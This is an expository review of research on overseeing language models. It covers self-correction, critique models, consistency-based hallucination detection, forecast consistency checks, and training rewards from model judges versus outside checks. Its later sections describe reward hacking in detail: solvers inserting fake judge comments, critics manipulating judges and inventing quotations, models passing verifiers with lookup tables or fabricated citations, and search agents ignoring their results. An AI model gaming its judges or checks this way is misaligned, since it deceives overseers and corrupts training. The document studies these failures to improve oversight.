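If finding the error is the hard part, a model should do well once someone points it out. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models correct their reasoning better when told where it went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of the problems in a set of responses by itself and 89% after receiving feedback. A small model improved from 26% to 53%, leaving nearly half of the problems unfixed even with feedback.

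*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a model could improve with much better feedback. A helper model, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, explained each mistake without giving away the answer. The solver could try up to ten times. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below what the researchers estimated they could reach by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. In some multiple-choice tests, models kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong.

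AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to seven problems. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems with detailed feedback, compared with 46.7% when it learned only that its answers were wrong. Outside feedback is therefore useful, but a judge can't assume that a model has fixed a mistake just because someone pointed it out.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, make the stronger claim that small models fail to use informative feedback effectively, which they argue from the models' internal activity. Their own scores are evidence against this. On questions about age stereotypes, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% when it was prompted to avoid bias, and to 98.8% with feedback from a stronger model. These results are weak evidence about finding mistakes in general, because the right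 answer to every question in the stereotype test is that the answer is unknown, and a warning about stereotypes nearly gives that away.

Models can also change their answers too readily. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer because a user objects and correcting a wrong one after seeing evidence. It warns that training a model to resist unsupported objections can make it less responsive to evidence.

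### Critiques written for human evaluators

A critique can be useful even if the model that wrote it can't use it to produce a better answer. A person may be able to confirm a flaw the critique points out, even if they would have missed it alone, as a judge can with a flaw a critic points out in a debate.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Some people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and others looked for problems. Those who saw eight critiques from a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for those who saw none. They also found more valid flaws per summary (0.96 against 0.62). About the same share of their criticisms were valid with help (71%) as without (73%), so the model's bad suggestions did not seem to mislead them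 much. The evaluators had the original text, so they could check each criticism against it.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognize some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw. They saw no clear evidence that this gap closed as models got larger. An evaluator who relies on written critiques gets no benefit from what a model recognizes but can't put into words.

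In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of those programs. CriticGPT saw only the question and the program. Human reviewers could also run the code and consult manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT still caught many more of the added bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries.

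CriticGPT also reported many more bugs that didn't exist, along with trivial complaints. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more than people working without it. Running the code could rule out many of these false reports.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". Second reviewers who saw its critiques found a substantial flaw in 24% of the answers it flagged and no substantial flaw in the rest. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

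More recent systems that review scientific papers also vary in how many flaws they invent. In *PRISM* (2026), the most thorough system found 64% of a pooled set of critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws that system reported were invented, compared with at least 16.2% for another system. The true rates are probably higher, because the model that checked the flaws tended to accept vague ones. *PRISM* didn't test whether human evaluators would notice the invented flaws.

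## What does agreement among a model's own answers show?

An overseer can ask a model the same question again and see whether the answer changes, instead of asking it to find flaws in its first answer. The judge in this kind of consistency check only has to compare answers, so it needs almost no knowledge of the subject. Altinisik and colleagues told their judge to decide whether two answers named the same person, group or place, and to ignore whether either was correct.

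### Asking again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this variation to detect invented facts. A model that knows a fact should keep repeating it, while a model that is guessing will probably guess differently next time. The version that Altinisik and colleagues used for short answers has four steps:

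1. The model answers once at temperature 0, which removes the randomness.
2. It answers the same question several more times at temperature 1.
3. A judge compares each new answer with the first.
4. If at least half of them support the first answer, the system returns it. Otherwise it declines to answer.

The comparison has to ignore differences in wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this by sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The semantic entropy of a question x is then

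SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. The share of sampled answers in each group is a good enough estimate of that probability.

Suppose a model gives Roosevelt's birth year ten times. If it says 1882 eight times and 1884 twice, the entropy of its answers is 0.50 (using natural logarithms). Ten different years would give 2.30. If all ten answers are the same, the entropy is 0, whether the year is 1882 or 1884.

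Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for a version that measured variation in exact wording. Llama 2 70B described a different function each time it was asked what the protein STARD10 does, and the method correctly flagged the answer. The method also wrongly flagged an answer about when a television service launched, because some answers gave the full date and others only the year.

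Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and they acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that recurs however the question is phrased.

A model may also repeat an answer only because the wording of the question leads it there. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore asks the same question in several equivalent forms. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) turns each important fact in a text into a separate question. In its example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked separately for the years, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch exposes the wrong date.

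These more elaborate questions have not clearly worked better than repeating the same question. In eight tests, Gupta and colleagues' method did better than the best version of SelfCheckGPT in three, equally well in one and worse in four, though it made fewer calls to the model. SAC3 did worse than their method in all six tests where they could run it.

### What agreement proves

Agreement among a model's answers doesn't prove that they are correct, because they all come from the same model and can repeat the same mistake. If two answers are incompatible, however, the overseer can tell without outside evidence that at least one is wrong. Checking a single text for contradictions can also miss errors because, as *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out, many factual errors don't contradict anything else in the text.

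Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each. It gets 70 right every time, 18 wrong in ways that vary between attempts, and 12 wrong in the same way every time. An overseer who discards every question with conflicting answers keeps 82, of which 70 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to about 85%. That is a useful gain for a check that needs no outside source, but the model repeats the 12 remaining errors every time, so asking it again won't expose them. In practice, the check would also discard some right answers, since models don't always repeat those either.

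Extra samples help reveal errors that a model makes often but not always. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all agree on it 59% of the time, but 15 samples will do so only 21% of the time. If the model gives that answer every time, the samples will always agree, however many are drawn.

The check also becomes less valuable if a better model makes fewer inconsistent errors but just as many consistent ones. Suppose the next model gets 12 of those 18 questions right but still repeats the 12 consistent errors. Discarding the inconsistent answers then raises the accuracy of the answers the overseer keeps from 82% to 87%, a gain of five points instead of 15.

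### Errors that a model repeats

As models get larger, a greater share of their errors seems to be self-consistent. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They took each model's wrong answers at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more answers to the same questions. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, the number of varying errors fell sharply with model size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

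They then tested whether several methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two question sets. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
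| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes of two models' internal activity | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on the repeated errors because Tan and colleagues chose them for their lack of variation. It probably scored below 0.5 in most cases because some correct answers vary, which makes them look less reliable than a repeated mistake.

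The other rows are more informative, because those methods don't compare answers and still did worse on repeated errors. A probe, which is a small network trained to recognize errors from the model's internal activity, did best among the methods that used only one model. But it needs training examples that someone has marked right or wrong, so it relies on some outside knowledge.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors that a model repeats consistently "stubborn" and notes that a method relying on disagreement to detect errors will treat them as true. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that measuring uncertainty can't deal with these errors, and that they may require better training data or fact-checking against external knowledge.

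### Asking a second model

A better formula for measuring agreement is unlikely to help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the best that any such method could do by training a neural network to predict errors from only the pattern of agreement among ten answers. The best existing formulas performed nearly as well as this network. The paper also cites earlier work in which the benefit of extra samples levelled off after about three to five.

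A second model can add information if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues' *The Detectability Gap* (2026) finds that whether a question produces a repeated error depends on the model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

This overlap is much smaller than the 60% in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but that figure counts only questions that both models got wrong. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B and presumably answered many of these questions correctly.

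The last row of the table shows what Tan and colleagues gained by using a second model. They gave it the first model's answer, applied a probe to the second model's internal activity and combined the results of the two probes. Even a small second model helped, though a larger one from a different family helped most.

Xue and colleagues offer a method that uses less computation and needs only the models' answers. The overseer samples ten answers from the first model, accepts the original answer if the samples agree closely, and rejects it if they disagree a lot. If the level of agreement falls in between, the overseer samples ten answers from a second model and checks whether they match the first model's.

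With Llama 3 70B as the second model, this raised AUROC by up to 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third, averaged over the models tested. Consulting the second model only on some questions saved a modest number of calls, because keeping 95% of the gain still required consulting it on 72% to 87% of the questions. Each call can also take much more compute than running the first model, about ten times as much if the second model has 70 billion parameters and the first has 7 billion.

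In the example of 100 questions, this rule would accept all 12 repeated errors without consulting the second model, because the first model's answers agree. To catch these errors, the overseer would have to consult the second model even when the first model's answers are consistent. If both models answer from memory, the check is still closed-book and won't catch a misconception they share.

### Comparing answers and searching for evidence

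*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested closed-book methods and retrieval on the same answers. Two models answered factual questions, and a judge with reference answers marked each response right or wrong. Seven of the closed-book methods compared sampled answers, including four versions of SelfCheckGPT. Four other methods searched Wikipedia and checked the answer against the passages they found. The table gives the best AUROC from each of these two groups.

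| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B: comparing answers | Llama 3.1 8B: searching Wikipedia | Qwen2.5 14B: comparing answers | Qwen2.5 14B: searching Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Comparisons (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Comparisons (HotpotQA) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
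| PopQA | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Retrieval scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Some of the margins are small enough to be chance, but each comparison used the best score from each group, which should favor the methods that compare answers because there were more of them. The retrieval was also basic, a keyword search of Wikipedia. Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, scoring between 0.31 and 0.55. This is far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, so the two tests must have differed in some important way.

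Su and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better overall. Their comparison includes closed-book methods that use the model's internal activity or the probabilities of its words, and with those included, closed-book methods had the best score in seven of the 12 cases. So their conclusion holds for closed-book detection in general, but not for methods that only compare answers.

The closed-book methods and retrieval tended to fail on different answers. When a method of one type was wrong, a method of the other type was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same type. Retrieval failed when it found no relevant passage. Closed-book methods sometimes rejected a correct answer because the model could phrase it in many ways. One such answer was a long reply explaining that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation.

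Su and colleagues therefore built a system that searches first and uses the model's own uncertainty only when the passages it finds are inconclusive. The system beat every individual method in seven of the 12 cases, a less consistent advantage than they suggest. On Qwen's answers to the two-step questions, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

An overseer can't look up who will win a future election, so they have to judge a forecast by other signs, such as whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Once the event has happened, the overseer can compare the forecasts with the result and see how useful those signs were. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* to test how well consistency predicts accuracy.

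"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tests whether the probabilities a model gives to logically related events fit together, such as whether those of an event and its negation add up to 1. It scores each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%, the score is about 0.01, the threshold for failing. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by ten points, but they score 0.057 because the measure penalizes errors near 0 or 1 more heavily. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

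The researchers used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with a worse Brier score across forecasters.

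| Check | What should hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second way of scoring violations gave higher correlations for the combined checks, 0.85 and 0.66. More consistent forecasters therefore tended to be more accurate, but these correlations compare forecasters overall and are little help in judging whether any single forecast is right. Part of the correlation exists because better models do better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues also tested only a limited set of forecasters, and the 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for individual checks, so it is probably partly due to luck.

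The conditional check may work best because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. The forecaster gives 0.5 for both, but the product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, but this did not reliably make them more accurate. For instance, if the model gave an event a 70% chance and its negation 50%, the adjustment would move them to about 60% and 40%. If the event then happened, the forecast for it would be worse than before. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks or on the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy. Paleka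 and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could likewise learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

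## Should the training reward come from a judge's opinion or from an outside check?

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in evaluation. When a developer uses a judge to compare finished models, the verdicts don't change the models' answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of wrong answer, the model will learn to give that kind of answer more often.

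Even a rare mistake can spread this way. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers uses a trick that earns an average reward of 0.8, while its ordinary answers earn 0.4. If each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward, the ratio of trick answers to ordinary ones doubles with every round of training. After 10 rounds, about half the answers use the trick, and after 20, nearly all do.

Programs that check answers have the same weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a model's average reward can rise while it gets worse at the intended task, because it produces more wrong answers that pass the check. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

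### Three rewards for the same mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues trained the same Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with three different rewards: a weaker judge's votes, the same judge's votes after it had read a critique of each solution, and the result of an answer checker. They used the reference answers to measure accuracy in all three versions, but used them for training only in the third.

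The critic was the same model in a different role, and it learned alongside the solver. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. So the critic gained whenever the judge doubted a solution, even a correct one. The critics in the untrained debates on code and puzzles had no such incentive to mislead. Earlier attempts to train debaters, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), assigned each model a side, so they could test whether training helped the judge but not whether it improved the models' own answers.

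The table shows the highest accuracy each version reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy (%) | Lower end of 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63 | 71.74 |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74 | 73.69 |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.30 | 75.85 |

Even without a critic, the judge trained a model to solve more of these problems than it could solve itself.

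Kenton and colleagues summarize the critic's benefit as "45% performance gap recovered". The gap between the answer checker and the judge alone is 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points. The critic added 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points, or 45% of that gap. This percentage is rough because it divides one small difference by another, and the checker's figure comes from a single run. If the checker's true peak were 75.85%, the same 2.11 points would be about 66% of the gap. The intervals also understate the uncertainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

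The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer without reference answers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth can fall even as the judge accepts more solutions. Suppose that early in training, 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Later, only 65 are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 28 of the 35 wrong ones. The judge now accepts 91% of solutions, up from 72%, but the correlation has fallen from 0.61 to 0.28. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

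The solver trained with the judge alone learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

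Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A slower solver would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses even if the critic did nothing. But the solver seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through, so hacking had some time to appear afterward. Slower training also doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

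When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the solver exploited it sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver rebut the critic helped more, raising accuracy nearly to what the stronger judge achieved with a critic. Rebuttals had added nothing measurable in the untrained debates and added nothing here with the stronger judge, so they may be useful mainly when the solver is trained against a weak judge.

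### Keeping the critic under control

Adding a critic introduced a second party that could exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed, so they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty for going over. All three limits worked, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

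The limits did not make the critic honest. One prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lowered its reward. It found real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capital letters to demand a rejection. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solution.

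Kenton and colleagues accept some of this, because a developer would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. They compare the critic to a defense lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable as long as false objections don't stop the solver from learning, but it is less reassuring if the same model has to serve as an honest critic later.

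In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the judge did worse. They trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with a much smaller Llama model as the main judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still rose, presumably because a good solution remained its best chance of winning, even against unfair criticism. But the published results come from only one run of each version.

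Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, which left it less to learn. The length of the critiques seems at least as likely to explain the difference. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, several times Kenton and colleagues' highest limit, and Kenton and colleagues' own critic dominated when it had no limit. If so, the two experiments largely support the same conclusion, that a critic trained to win will learn to manipulate the judge unless something restrains it.

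It's also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that weren't trained alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than the judge alone. But they cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by sampling many responses and keeping the best. Critiques improved accuracy in that experiment, although optimizing the critic added little.

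Two simpler changes failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the solver exploited the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse reward hacking later.

Kenton and colleagues also used the reference answers to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that can recognize an error may still struggle to get a weak judge to act on it.

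### Why a reward that generalizes can be bad news

When the reward came from the answer checker, the model earned much higher rewards on the problems it trained on than on new ones. This gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge, with or without a critic. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training data, the gap widened much more with the answer checker than with the judge.

Part of what the model learned here was how to persuade the judge, which may explain the small gap between training and new problems. A comment that impersonates the judge works on almost any problem, while a method for counting arrangements may not help with geometry. Kenton and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively and say that they don't fully understand the gap. A small gap is normally a good sign because it means the model has learned something general, but in this case a developer who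 sees the judge's reward rise on new problems can't conclude that the model is getting better at mathematics.

The answer checker produced the best model, but it gives full reward even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. More importantly, it needs a reference answer, and many tasks don't have one. For example, tests can show whether a program gives the right output, but not whether other people will find it easy to maintain. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to rely on model judges for such tasks, including open-ended research and tasks that would take a person too long to review.

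### Giving the reward model tools

Developers can also keep a model as the judge and let it look things up or run code. A conventional reward model gives an answer y to a question x a score r(x, y) using only stored knowledge. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, by reducing

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the better answer and y_l is the worse one. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred.

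*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, an early open-world reward model that could use a calculator, run code, search the web or consult other tools before scoring an answer. It picked the better of two answers 93.3% of the time, against 75.6% for the same base model without tools. It made no errors on questions about dates and the weather, where memory helps little. When the researchers replaced a report of sunny weather with one of rain, its verdicts mostly changed to match, so it was using what it looked up.

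Search was harder to use well. When Themis learned to use all the tools together, it scored 64.9% on questions that called for a Google search, below the plain reward model's 72.4%. Li and colleagues blame the mixed sources of the training data, which included Reddit.

More recent judges learn when to use a tool through reinforcement learning. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run Python code before its verdict. Its reward was

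R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × T).

C is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the judge follows the required format and its code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict with broken code earns only 0.1. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge earns the full reward only if it uses no code.

One test asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 O's. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, and found some lower-case text in the second, so it correctly chose the first. The original model tried to count by reading, found 23 and 20, and chose the second.

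The table compares the original 8-billion-parameter model, which did not use code, with the version of TIR-Judge trained without examples from a stronger model. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the better response.

| Type of question | Original model | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2 | 94.0 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 58.4 | 80.8 |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8 | 68.8 |
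| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Average | 65.5 | 75.7 |

The gains are largest where the judge can settle the question by running code and small where it also needs specialist knowledge, which a Python interpreter doesn't supply. The best text-only judge of similar size in the comparison averaged 66.9%.

Both the training and the tool contributed. Giving the original model a code tool without training raised its average by only 0.2 points. Xu and colleagues also trained a text-only judge on the same data. The judge trained with code did better on reasoning and precise instructions, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

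TIR-Judge was better than a strong text-only judge at choosing the best of several answers from other models. But the paper leaves training a model against it for future work, so these results don't show whether access to code makes a judge harder to exploit. *OpenReward* (2025) takes a similar approach to long factual answers. It trains a reward model to retrieve evidence before scoring them, and reports much better judgments than those of earlier reward models.

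### Paying only for answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used web pages to train a model to make fewer false claims. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers search the web for each question and save up to ten relevant pages.
2. The model writes an answer.
3. A keyword search picks the eight passages from the saved pages that best match the question and answer.
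4. A second model reads the answer and the passages, looking for contradictions.
5. The answer earns 1 if there are none and 0 if there are any.

The training also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behavior. Without this penalty, the model could get the full reward by replying "I don't know" to everything, since the passages can't contradict that answer.

Chen and colleagues compared this with two other rewards. One was a model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, without retrieval. The other, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims, checks each against retrieved passages and scores the answer by the share of claims the passages support. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent. The skill tests cover instructions, knowledge, reasoning and coding. The last column shows one of these tests, AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model judge prefers Qwen3-8B's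 answers to another model's.

| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Average of ten skill tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5 | 27.6 | 62.2 | 53.9 |

Training on the quality rating made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1, so a model could raise its rating much more by adding detail than by getting its facts right. Both rewards that used retrieval greatly reduced false claims. The all-or-nothing reward did so with little loss of other skills, but this was partly guaranteed because Chen and colleagues stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any skill test.

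Much of the improvement on short answers came from the model declining to answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. The trained model declined 55% of the questions. When it had to guess, it still got about as many right as before, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

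A graded score is easier to exploit because a model can raise it without fixing any errors. Suppose an answer contains four true claims and one false one, so it scores 0.8. If the model adds five obvious truths, the score rises to 0.9 with the error still there. Under the all-or-nothing reward, both versions earn 0. The model trained on VeriScore drifted towards vague, general statements that were easy to support.

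The all-or-nothing reward has a different weakness in that it favors short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims has about a 60% chance of containing no errors, while one with 30 claims has about 21%. When the penalty for changing its behavior was weak, the model learned to give brief, uninformative replies. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

Checking the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit seems to help. When Chen and colleagues simply converted VeriScore to a yes or no, giving a reward of 1 to any answer that scored above 0.5, the reward remained sensitive to style and the model's other skills suffered. Having the contradiction-finding model score answers from 0 to 10 also failed, because the trained model learned which style of answer scored higher. Even a whole-answer check can't detect a false claim that the retrieved pages don't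 mention.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An outside check can miss errors in the parts of a task it doesn't cover. For example, a program can pass every available test and still fail on other inputs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in puzzles where a model must infer a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the model's rule gave the right label for each example. Some models passed by listing the examples and their labels instead of finding a rule.

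Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in models trained without it, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that RLVR is the cause, but it fits what we would expect when training rewards any answer that passes the check.

Such gaps are common. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites an audit by Zhong and colleagues that found 16% of 1,968 tasks with hand-written checkers were exploitable. Some checkers also contain a model judge, so they share the weaknesses of judges. In training runs for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to write text that led the checker's judge to accept wrong actions, and adding a style check stopped this.

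A developer can also audit some of the answers during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes adjusting the training with correctness labels from these audits, and finds that this reduces hacking and increases correctness in a simplified learning problem. The method requires someone who can tell whether the audited answers are right.

Citations are especially easy to use for show. Naboulsi tested twelve open models on 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research. Overall, 4.8% of citations were fabricated before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 56.7% were fabricated after. Asking for sources greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original ones. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, scored the post-trained models' answers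 higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations.

A judge that never looks up citations could therefore reward a model for inventing them. Naboulsi concludes that models may learn to invent citations this way, but that this has not been proven, because they may instead be following the instruction to cite something. An experiment that changed the reward during training could distinguish between the two explanations.

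Checking that every cited source exists would catch invented sources, but a model could still cite a real source it had never opened. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests for this loophole in a reward for search agents. The researchers took finished answers and replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent had not retrieved. The altered answer scored at least as well as the original 4.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when the researchers chose the highest-scoring of up to eight replacements. A heavier penalty for citing unretrieved passages reduced both figures to zero on 593 questions. Adding a larger set of penalties still let 3.4% of the replacements succeed, because replacing a citation sometimes removed one that another rule was penalizing.

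Closing the loophole had less effect on training. With the heavier penalty, citations became slightly more accurate, but the model didn't cite unretrieved passages any less often. The penalty had applied in only 18 of 58,368 training attempts, so the model had little chance to learn from it.

An agent may retrieve a source that does not support its claim, or retrieve a source and not use it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes search agents that made the required tool calls but whose answers did not depend on the results. The paper argues that agents can do this more easily with search than with code, because a program's output usually feeds directly into the answer and its failures are visible. A model can run a search, ignore the results and answer from memory. If the answer is right, the model still earns the full reward when that reward is based on the answer and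 the format.

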